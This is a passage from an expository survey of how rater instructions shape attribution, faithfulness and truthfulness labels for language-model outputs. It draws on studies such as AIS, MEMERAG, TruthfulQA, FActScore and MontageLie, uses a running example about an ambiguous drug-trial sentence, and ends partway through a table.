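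An output sentence is attributable if the system supplies a source, the sentence is interpretable, its meaning in context (its "explicature") is a statement that stands on its own, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that this statement is true according to the source. Requiring a statement excludes questions, such as "Have you heard that album?"

The set *E*(*c*, *x*) contains only paraphrases of one meaning, so it can't include all three readings of the drug sentence, which are true in different circumstances. Anyone who applies the definition must either choose one reading or declare the meaning unclear, which would make the sentence uninterpretable. Few raters would call such a plain sentence uninterpretable. The guideline for conversational answers lists vague or ambiguous meaning as a reason to call a sentence uninterpretable, but its example is an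 unclear pronoun.

The paraphrases in that guideline also fill simple gaps. If a user asks which network shows *Days of Our Lives* and the system answers "NBC", the rater should understand "Days of our lives is on NBC." Grice could easily have accounted for additions like this. Relevance theorists needed the term for disputed additions, such as "because of the drug", and the paraphrases don't help raters with those.

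The drug sentence could also fail the first stage because it doesn't say which drug it means. In the summarisation task the context is always empty, and Rashkin and colleagues name definite phrases at first mention as one source of ambiguity, so a summary that began with "the drug" might fail. Raters rejected one summary that referred to "the white chevrolet suv" without introducing it, although it also contained repetitive wording. The drug sentence should pass if the summary has already named the drug.

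### From the definition to the raters' two questions

Raters answer only the two questions in the formal definition, without seeing the definition itself. They first decide whether they can interpret the output, then whether the source supports it. Under the guideline, they answer the second question by working out what information the output provides and then applying the "according to" test.

The "according to" test works well for invented facts. "According to the trial report, the drug caused kidney damage" is plainly wrong if the report never mentions kidneys. But the test can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. "According to the trial report, some patients improved after taking the drug" is still open to the same three interpretations. The guideline for conversational answers also recommends a journalist's standard from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, which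 asks whether the source's author would accept the sentence as an accurate representation. The researchers who ran the trial found no difference between the drug and the placebo, so they would probably not accept the sentence about patients improving. A rater who relies on this standard may therefore reject a sentence that passes the "according to" test.

Rashkin and colleagues also let raters use some reasoning. If a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, it can support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. But a rater needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which some raters won't, and must assume that the claim concerns the versions shown in cinemas.

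Rashkin and colleagues hide the source during the first stage because readers would otherwise use it to fill gaps in unclear writing. They report that hiding it was crucial for making raters strict, but they give no figures for the same question with the source visible.

The same precaution would help when raters decide what the output says, but the design applies it only to judgments of interpretability. Raters do this in the second stage, when they can already see the source. Under the guideline for conversational answers, they must ignore the source completely during this step, which is hard after reading there that all forty patients on the drug improved. An evaluator could avoid the problem by having raters paraphrase the output before they see the source.

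The attribution test is demanding. Only 54% of the human-written reference summaries that raters could interpret passed it, compared with 99% of summaries from a system that copied sentences from the news article. One reference summary said that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their league, which the article never mentioned. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the journalist expected readers to know this. A rater who also knew it would still have to reject the summary.

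### Agreement among the AIS raters

Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, did the labelling. All were native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics. They first completed a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which they had to justify every rating in writing. The research team used these explanations to find common errors and revise the instructions. Raters later collected cases they found difficult. The researchers decided these cases, and recurring patterns went into the guideline. Five raters then judged each item.

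The table shows how far the raters agreed. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match.

| Task | Interpretable: pairwise agreement | Interpretable: alpha | Attributable: pairwise agreement | Attributable: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Answers to factual questions (QReCC) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Conversation about Wikipedia topics | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
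| Descriptions of tables | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Raters agreed least on summaries. Rashkin and colleagues suggest the reason is length, since a summary gives raters more to disagree about than a one-line answer. They asked raters to give each summary a single label because two sentences can each be accurate but mislead together, for example by changing the order of events.

Two of the researchers also labelled 50 summaries and 50 QReCC answers as experts. They worked separately, then discussed their labels until they agreed, and marked some cases as acceptable either way. Agreement between raters and experts on the summaries had an alpha of 0.61 for attributability, not far below the raters' agreement with one another, and −0.04 for interpretability.

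The negative alpha means that raters and experts agreed slightly less often than they would by chance. They gave the same answer 60% of the time, and the formula for alpha implies that chance alone would have produced about 62%. The raters agreed moderately with each other (0.46), but their answers to this question barely predict the experts' answers. For QReCC answers, alpha between raters and experts was 0.54 on both questions.

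The raters were more lenient than the experts, mostly when the output or source was vague. In one summary, a television presenter "missed out the letter 'c' when he scrawled the word on a whiteboard", but the summary doesn't include the word. Raters accepted this as interpretable, and the experts did not. The summaries came from a dataset built on journalists' highlights, which often rely on a headline or picture that the rater can't see. Many disagreements over QReCC answers concerned names. A model's answer might refer to John Adams where the source has only "adams", and the experts were less willing to assume that these were the same man.

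Rashkin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in background, incentives and procedure. The experts knew the framework firsthand, could take their time, and discussed each case. The wording probably contributed too. The question was whether the information is interpretable "to you", and a rater who has understood that a presenter misspelled a word on live television can say yes. The experts knew that the question was meant to catch sentences with unclear truth conditions. If the wording did contribute, a better question would be "Could you restate every sentence so that someone who has seen nothing else would know exactly what it claims?"

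Agreement with the experts' labels shows whether raters applied the standard as its designers intended, which is the relevant test for a prescriptive guideline. The experts' labels do not show that the raters were wrong about what readers understand. Rashkin and colleagues were not very concerned about the mismatch because the first question serves mainly as a filter, and raters and experts usually agreed on attribution.

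### How MEMERAG raised its agreement

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater guideline that failed at first. The benchmark contains answers that language models wrote from Wikipedia passages in five languages, with a faithfulness label on every sentence. In a pilot, three raters judged ten English outputs. They could mark a sentence as supported or choose among six kinds of error, such as contradiction or a shift in nuance, plus "other mistake". Agreement was very low. In another round with only three error labels (opinion stated as fact, wrong conclusion and other mistake), agreement (Gwet's AC1) was still only 0.45.

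They then studied the disagreements, held more rounds of calibration and made four changes to the guideline:

1. They added the label "challenging to determine".
2. They split the labels into a coarse level (supported, not supported or challenging to determine) and a fine level that gives the reason.
3. They made raters follow a flow chart.
4. They replaced the names of the fine labels with numbers, because raters could misinterpret the names.

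AC1 rose to 0.81 on the coarse labels, but all the changes were made at once. The split into two levels could produce much of the rise without any improvement in how raters judged, though Cruz Blandón and colleagues credit the flow chart when they discuss the agreement in the finished dataset.

For example, suppose two raters label 100 sentences. Both accept the same 60 and reject the same 40, but they choose the same kind of error for only 10 of the rejected sentences. With the same judgments, their agreement is 70% if the kind of error counts and 100% if all errors count as "not supported". The pilot figure of 0.45 appears to come from labels that distinguished kinds of error, while 0.81 comes from labels that did not.

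The later data fit this explanation. Cruz Blandón and colleagues also released an extended dataset in which five raters judged every sentence.

| Language (extended dataset) | Sentences | AC1, coarse labels | AC1, fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 276 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 370 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 208 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

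After all the revisions, English raters' agreement on the fine labels was 0.41, slightly below the pilot's 0.45. The comparison is rough because the revised scheme has more fine labels, which give raters more ways to disagree. Still, it gives little reason to think the flow chart helped raters identify the same problem in a sentence. The team could estimate the new guideline's effect without collecting new ratings by merging the error labels from the second pilot and recalculating AC1. If the result was already near 0.8, the guideline added little.

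The extra label, "challenging to determine", is a less likely cause, because raters of the extended dataset didn't have it and their coarse agreement in English was still 0.83. Calibration is harder to rule out, since discussing disputed cases can teach raters what the researchers prefer even if nobody writes it down. For the finished benchmark, the team also used a language model to highlight passages that might support each sentence. Highlights may help raters agree by drawing their attention to the same evidence, but raters who rely on them could also all miss the same relevant passage if it isn't highlighted.

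Small samples add to the uncertainty. The pilots used ten outputs, and the AC1 of 0.93 for English in the main benchmark was calculated from only 13 sentences.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement over fine labels to ambiguity in the guideline and perhaps to irreducible subjectivity in the task. Some of it may come from raters reading the same sentence differently. A rater who takes the drug sentence to mean "not all of them" could label it a contradiction, while one who reads it causally might label it wrong reasoning. Both labels count as "not supported" at the coarse level. The result favours Manning's practical worry over Zaenen and colleagues' proposal, at least for this set of categories. But an evaluator looking for evidence that raters understood the outputs differently would also look at disagreement on the fine labels.

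### What truth means in TruthfulQA

Raters labeling truthfulness have no source text to compare an answer with, so their instructions must define what counts as true and explain how to label an answer that makes no claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did both for *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition counts as false, so following the rules of astrology does not make a horoscope true.

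Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know", a refusal to comment and a true but irrelevant remark all qualified. They scored informativeness separately to keep a model from doing well by dodging every question. In 2021, the best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Those scores are now dated, but evaluators still have to decide how to treat evasive answers. MASK, an honesty benchmark from 2025, puts them in a separate category.

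The rule works better for uninformative replies than for misleading ones. Suppose a user asks whether a drug works and the model replies, "Some patients improved after taking it." The reply is literally true, but as an answer to the question it strongly suggests yes. A rater who treats it as an irrelevant truth would call it truthful, and one who treats it as an answer would call it false or at least unproven. The instruction should specify whether raters judge the reply alone or together with the question. The word "literal" probably won't settle this for every rater, since participants in Doran and colleagues' experiment counted more implicatures when told to judge literal meaning than when told to judge as Literal Lucy.

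### Examples teach more than the definitions say

When a definition doesn't cover a case, raters are likely to copy the examples in the instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, a study of 14 language-understanding benchmarks. The examples given to crowdworkers often followed recognisable patterns, and the workers repeated those patterns in the items they wrote, which the paper calls instruction bias. This bias can make models look more capable than they are, because the benchmark mostly tests the same few patterns.

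The finding doesn't carry over directly to raters of outputs, because those workers were writing new items, while raters judge existing ones and can't make causal claims more common in a summary. Examples may still teach raters what kind of error to look for. If every unsupported example in a guideline contains a wrong name or date, a rater could check the drug sentence for those, find no errors and mark it "supported". If the only example turns "after" into "because of", the same rater may start to see causal claims where there are none.

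Pairs of examples can limit this problem. If raters should count implied causes, the guideline could contrast "She took the pill and her headache went away", which suggests that the pill helped, with "She took the pill and missed her bus", which implies no cause. Evaluators should also check agreement on sentences that don't resemble any example, because high agreement on close copies would show only that raters remember the examples.

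### Comparisons of one instruction with another

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to differently worded instructions for labelling claims in the same outputs as true or supported. Most advice on wording therefore rests on experience, on before-and-after comparisons like MEMERAG's, or on experiments with short dialogues.

Rashkin and colleagues gave 200 news summaries to different groups of untrained raters. One group used the original two-stage design, and the others used versions that dropped the question about interpretability, replaced yes and no with a five-point scale, or asked about each sentence separately. They then compared each group's majority labels with the experts' labels on 50 summaries.

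| Version | Matched the experts, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original design | 27 |
| No question about interpretability | 26 |
| Five-point scale, 4 or 5 counts as attributable | 27 |
| Five-point scale, only 5 counts as attributable | 31 |
| Separate judgement of each sentence | 29 |

None of the versions differed significantly from the original, and all of them ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who only needs to know which system is better. But with only 50 summaries, it is weak evidence that the design makes no difference to the labels. On ten summaries, only one of the strict five-point version and the original was correct: the five-point version on seven and the original on three. The researchers would have needed about 235 expert-labelled summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

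Even with more summaries, a difference between versions could reflect the people in each group, because Rashkin and colleagues recruited only five to ten raters per version and do not say whether they assigned them at random. They also changed the structure of the task but largely kept the same definition of support. Without the first question, raters were less confident that they understood the instructions (3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.5) but more confident in their answers (4.5, compared with 4.2), which is a reason not to use raters' confidence to choose between guidelines.

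Cruz Blandón and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of wording, but with automated judges. They gave four language models the same sentences with and without instructions from the human guideline. Without those instructions, the prompt asked only whether the evidence supported the answer. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares, the share of supported sentences it labels correctly and the share of unsupported sentences it labels correctly.

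| Automated judge | Short prompt | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 57.9% |

All four improved, so wording alone can change labels when the rater is a model. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less guidance or follow it better. The gain also doesn't show that the guideline separates supported from unsupported answers correctly. The human raters had used the same guideline, so a model that follows it should match them more often even if its rules are poor. Under one rule in the prompt, an answer is unsupported if it changes the certainty, specificity or nuance of the source, so writing "some" where the report has "all" is enough to make the drug sentence unsupported.

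A proper test would randomly assign several dozen human raters to either the old or the new instructions and give them all the same outputs. Most outputs could come from ordinary use, with some sentences added that raters should label differently under the two sets of instructions. If both groups labelled those sentences the same way, the new wording would have failed, even if the raters agreed closely with one another.

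### Three instructions for the drug sentence

Suppose that the summary has already named the drug, and that raters must label "Some patients improved after taking the drug" as supported or unsupported. According to the report, everyone in the trial improved, on the drug or on the placebo. An evaluator who wants to catch only false statements could write:

"Judge only the literal meaning of the sentence. 'Some' means at least one, and 'after' means only that one event came later than another. If the report confirms that meaning, mark the sentence 'supported', even if you find it misleading."

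The label should be "supported". A rater who chooses "unsupported" has broken a stated rule, and the evaluator can correct her.

A hospital that worries about what patients will believe needs a different instruction:

"Imagine a patient who is deciding whether to take the drug and will read only this summary. The patient will understand 'some' to mean that others did not improve. If the summary says that people got better after a treatment, the patient will understand that the treatment helped, unless the summary says otherwise. Mark the sentence 'supported' only if the report backs everything the patient will understand from it."

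The label should be "unsupported". The report contradicts the first suggestion and gives no evidence for the second. Without the two sentences that state these suggestions, raters would have to guess what the patient would infer, and the hospital could not tell whether a wrong label came from a wrong guess or from a mistake about the trial.

The third instruction is descriptive:

"Before you open the report, write down in your own words what you take this sentence to mean. Then open the report and mark whether it supports what you wrote. We want to know how you read the sentence, and there is no correct reading."

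This one should receive both labels. Raters who write "at least one person got better" should choose "supported", and those who write "the drug helped" or "it didn't work for everyone" should choose "unsupported". The evaluator should recruit raters who resemble the summary's readers and report the split instead of a majority label. If 18 of 30 raters choose "unsupported", the estimated share is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 78%. A hospital comparing two wordings of the summary will therefore usually need more than 30 readers for each.

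## Labelling whole answers, sentences or single claims

The drug sentence would normally be one of several in a summary. An evaluator can ask raters for one label on the whole summary, one on each sentence, or one on each claim within a sentence. Labelling smaller units shows where an error is, but it takes longer, and raters may miss how the parts fit together.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these drawbacks. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and two older language models (GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B) wrote the rest. The physicians rated some answers as a whole. For the others, they rated a sample of up to six sentences, one at a time, with the full answer in view.

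| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Correctness of doctors' answers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Correctness of GPT-4's answers | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Correctness of Llama's answers | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The high agreement on whether sentences were correct is less impressive than it looks. Randolph's kappa, the coefficient that Bologna and colleagues used, can be high simply because one label dominates, as can Gwet's AC1. Raters who each marked a random 97% of sentences correct, about the average share in the table, would score 0.91, slightly more than the physicians did.

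The doctors' answers did much worse when raters labelled whole answers than when they labelled single sentences. The doctors' answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down on correctness for saying less. If so, a rater's overall impression of an answer can make a label too harsh as well as too lenient.

Rating only three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the answer as a whole, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating all six sentences. Sampling saves money over rating every sentence if the evaluator wants an average. It works badly for checking whether an answer contains any error. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

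### Whether raters apply the strict rule

Evaluators usually intend a whole summary to be labelled faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* examines whether raters' labels fit this rule. Suppose the source supports all but the middle sentence of a three-sentence summary. With 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, the sentence labels are 1, 0 and 1. The rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary is unfaithful. But the mean is 0.67, and a rater who goes by the general impression may call the summary faithful.

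The researchers had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks that give each summary a single label. They then checked whether the minimum or the mean of each summary's sentence judgements correlated better with the benchmark's labels. Each cell in the table lists the minimum first and the mean second.

| Automated judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
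|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers call this tendency averaging bias. These counts treat the tie in the table as a win for the minimum, which did better before rounding. On AggreFact-CNN the differences are at most 0.02, while each correlation has a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.10.

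A small difference doesn't clear the raters either, because the mean and the minimum usually move together. Suppose raters follow the strict rule, the judge makes no mistakes, and each of a summary's M sentences is supported with probability p. The minimum then correlates perfectly with the labels, and the mean correlates at

ρ = √[ M·pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹) ]

For three sentences and p = 0.8, this is already 0.89. In the researchers' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean was only 0.03 ahead even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

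### Whether the judges' mistakes explain the result

The minimum could also do worse because the judges' mistakes affect it more than they affect the mean. If a judge wrongly flags 13% of supported sentences, it will flag at least one sentence in 34% of fully supported three-sentence summaries. One false flag lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the mean only to 0.67. The mean could therefore match the labels better even if every rater had applied the strict rule.

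To rule this out, the researchers calculated how many sentences a judge could mislabel before strict labels would favour the mean. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, they found no limit below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. They then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves and compared the judges' labels with their own. The judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, and each was below its limit.

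*Averaging Bias* states that the 95% intervals were below the limits too, but in its detailed results all five intervals cross the limit on AggreFact-CNN and three do on AggreFact-Other. Even the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, had an interval of 4% to 22% on AggreFact-CNN. The calculation also assumes that judges flag good sentences as often as they miss bad ones, although the prompt told them to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. So we can't rule out the judges' mistakes as the cause from the correlations alone, at least on the two AggreFact benchmarks.

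The manual review is more convincing. The researchers looked for summaries labelled "faithful" although all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. For each benchmark, they took up to 25 of these summaries and checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful on review |
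|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Some of these are errors. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but the article said the manager was six games away from the title. Others are leftovers from web pages, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A rater might reasonably ignore that line because it makes no claim about the article.

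### What else could produce the pattern

The summary labels in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) can't show how raters behave, because no rater produced them. Li, Cheng and colleagues counted the summaries that came with a set of news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write a false version of each. They used raters for another part of the benchmark. *Averaging Bias* notes that some of the original summaries end with stray links and teasers for other articles. A summary with one such line has a minimum sentence score of 0, a high mean score and an automatic "faithful" label, which is enough to make the mean fit the labels better than the minimum does.

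The mean also beat the minimum for every judge on AggreFact-Other, but the researchers set aside 54% of its sentences as fragments or unclear when labelling them. Only one of the 25 summaries they sampled mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and only mixed summaries can separate the mean from the minimum. For two of the five judges, the maximum did better than the mean. A rater who followed the maximum would accept a summary if even one sentence was supported, and nobody suggests that raters do this. Faulty sentence splitting seems a likelier explanation for these results.

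The researchers repeated the analysis on single sentences, which is better evidence because raters had labelled those sentences directly. A model split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into roughly five claims each, and the same five judges checked every claim. The mean beat the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. But when the researchers reviewed 20 sentences that raters had accepted and all five judges had faulted, they confirmed an error in only nine. One of those nine sentences says that a resolution passed with unanimous support, while the source says only that "the ayes have it".

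Raters therefore accept summaries and sentences that contain errors. It is less clear whether they weigh the good parts against the bad, because overlooking errors would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a rater follows the strict rule of rejecting any summary with an unsupported sentence, but notices each such sentence only 60% of the time. She will accept 40% of the summaries with one unsupported sentence, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three. Her acceptance rate will rise with the proportion of supported sentences, even though she never weighs them against the unsupported ones.

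A reminder that one error is enough to make a text unfaithful would help raters who average, while those who overlook errors need shorter texts or more time. An evaluator could tell the two groups apart by having raters list any unsupported sentences before they label the whole text. A rater who lists one and still chooses "faithful" is not applying the strict rule. If a rater lists none, she either missed the error or read the sentence in a way that made it true.

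### Splitting sentences into atomic facts

A sentence can also contain several claims, some true and some false. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for machine-written biographies, therefore uses a language model to split each sentence into short statements called atomic facts, then checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of atomic facts that the source supports, so an output with 30 of its 40 facts supported scores 75%.

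The score therefore depends on how the model splits the sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the model splits the sentence into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both statements are wrong and the score is 0%. If it writes one statement each for French, mathematician, philosopher and food critic, the score is 50%. The strict rule rejects the sentence either way, so the split only affects evaluations that report a share of claims.

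Wanner and colleagues applied several methods of splitting text into statements to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, and FActScore changed with the method. The number of statements per biography that the original text supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The method that produced the most supported statements used examples in which each statement gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an idea from Bertrand Russell. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) found in *FactEHR*, which used 2,168 clinical notes, that some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, and that more facts did not mean better coverage of the note.

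People also disagree about how to split text into claims. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, split 13 German administrative documents into atomic facts by hand, with two people independently splitting three of them. The guidelines covered pronouns, conditions and lists joined by "and", and the team revised them several times, yet agreement remained "highly variable". Some of the disagreement was about how finely to split. Schmidt and colleagues give the example "The dog was brown and very tall", which contains two facts, or three if "tall" and "very tall" are counted separately. Annotators also differed over whether to repeat a condition in every fact it applied to. If a benefit is available only to residents over 65, one annotator might write "The benefit is 200 euros a month" while another includes the age condition in that fact.

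Three documents is a very small sample, and a program matched the two people's facts by similarity of wording and meaning, so some of the variation may come from the matching. But splitting is also hard in itself because it has no natural end, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" gives one statement about each state, but one could keep splitting until one reached "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim. Practice helped more on the simpler question of whether a sentence contains any checkable fact. Their three raters' alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 on the final labels for 6,490 sentences.

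Some recent results make splitting look less risky. The *VetScore* paper (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the scores of those 11 by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting claims before checking them raised an automated fact-checker's accuracy on all five benchmarks by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on complex scientific claims.

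These findings are compatible with Wanner and colleagues' result. The *VetScore* team repaired mistakes within one method of splitting, while Wanner and colleagues compared methods that could all be reasonable. The gains in *CREDENCE* concern the final verdict on a claim, which can stay the same when the number of parts changes. The rule for combining the parts still matters, and *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two ways, once as a majority vote among the parts and once as letting a single refuted part decide the verdict.

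An evaluator can avoid disagreement over how to split an answer by giving every rater the same list of claims, but raters may still disagree about the verdicts. For *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), three raters compared 1,687 fixed statements with models' answers. Their agreement was 0.62, measured by a version of kappa for several raters.

### Rewriting a claim to stand alone

A rater who sees a claim without its original sentence may not be able to tell what the claim is about. Splitting methods therefore often rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, a step called decontextualization. For example, "He resigned that year" might become "The finance minister resigned in 2019."

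Metropolitansky and Larson show that an extracted claim can be clear on its own but omit context that affects whether a fact-checker judges it true. In their example, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes the regulation of AI may mark this claim false, even though his view on AI is no reason to reject the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, checking both versions, and treating the missing context as important if the verdicts differ.

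Comparing verdicts can still miss a mistake, as one of their examples shows. "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy. A fact-checker might correctly mark both versions "supported", but base the verdict on the short one on an article about a building architect named Miller, which has nothing to do with the original sentence.

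Rewriting a sentence also fixes its interpretation before any rater sees it. A splitting method might do any of the four things below with "Some patients improved after taking the drug", which comes from the summary of a trial in which everyone improved, whether they took the drug or the placebo.

| Rewritten claim | What the rewriting decided | Verdict against the report |
|---|---|---|
| At least one patient in the trial improved after taking the drug. | "Some" sets no upper limit | Supported |
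| Some patients took the drug. / Some patients improved. | "After" adds nothing worth checking | Both supported |
| Some patients in the trial did not improve. | "Some" means "not all" | Contradicted |
| The drug made some patients improve. | "After" means "because of" | Unsupported |

Raters would probably agree on the verdict in every row. That agreement would not show how people understand the original sentence, because the model's rewrite had already limited them to one reading. An evaluator who compares raters' agreement before and after splitting could easily conclude, wrongly, that the raters had improved.

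Instructions for the rewriting can also conflict. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) requires statements that stand alone, with names in place of pronouns, but forbids adding information that the paragraph doesn't explicitly state. For example, a standalone version of "Everyone improved" has to specify everyone in the trial. If the paragraph doesn't state this explicitly, the model has to break one of the rules.

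Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own system, shows some of these decisions by putting inferred material in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". It also tries to resolve ambiguity from context before splitting a sentence. Brackets mark additions, but they wouldn't show that the second row of the table has dropped the link between the drug and the improvement. To catch that, raters need to see the original sentence next to the claim and be able to object to the rewriting.

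Checks on rewriting may also miss these choices. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original responses and found one factual error and 13 claims (3.2%) that were correct but unclear without their context. This suggests that the rewriting handled pronouns and missing names well. But if a response says "after" and the extracted claim says "because of", a checker who reads both as causal will not record an error.

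### When supported sentences mislead together

Some errors come from how the sentences are arranged, so no label on a single claim can catch them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story about Amy, Mike and John. In the true version, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and later she goes out with John. The misleading version reports the same events but puts the outing with John before the violence, so Amy seems to have provoked it. A rater who checks each event separately will find support for all of them.

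Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 such cases, from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. The researchers measured how often an evaluator scored a correct summary above a misleading one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini judging the whole text at once, did so 64.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better as whole-text judges, but a method that checks each fact alone has no access to the order of events, however good its model is.

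To fix this, Zheng and colleagues check the order of events along with the facts, and their method beat the other fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%. It would not help with misleading omissions. A summary of the drug trial might say, "Forty patients took the drug. All forty improved." The report supports both sentences, and their order is right. But all forty patients on the placebo improved too, and a reader who doesn't know that will probably conclude that the drug works.

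Raters can catch this omission only if asked about the summary as a whole. Rashkin and colleagues gave that as a reason for collecting a single label per summary, but one label then has to cover both the separate facts and the overall impression. An evaluator could instead ask raters to label each sentence in context and then answer, "Would someone who read only this summary believe something that the report doesn't support?" The sentence labels would show which facts are wrong, and a "yes" after two "supported" labels would point to the missing placebo group.

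## Labelling sentences with more than one reading

Raters sometimes disagree, whether they label whole answers, sentences or single claims. Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as misreading a number or clicking the wrong option. Others arise because a sentence has two reasonable readings, and an evaluator who "corrects" one of the raters then loses the evidence that the sentence is ambiguous.

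### Telling errors from real differences

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, in which raters decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or neither. According to *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowdworkers rejudge nearly 500 existing items and found disagreements that they could not dismiss as noise. The ChaosNLI dataset (2020) gathered 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, and raters remained divided on most of them. If a few careless raters had caused the disagreement, that many labels should have shown a large majority for one answer. However, ChaosNLI used items on which earlier raters had already disagreed, so it shows that disagreement can persist but not how common it is.

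Raters can keep disagreeing about a sentence even when only one answer is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "She began the book", where readers must supply an activity such as reading or writing. Its raters disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, and typically only one label was correct. Similarly, if a rater accepts "The drug made patients improve" because she can't think of another reason for their recovery, she has made a mistake about the evidence, even if many other raters make it too.

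To separate mistakes from legitimate differences, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four raters label 500 items from ChaosNLI, the same items that Chew and colleagues reanalysed. Raters could give an item more than one label, and they explained each label they gave. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

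In one item, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation, in short | Its author, later | The other three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | $5 for a piece of newspaper | Rejected it | All rejected it |
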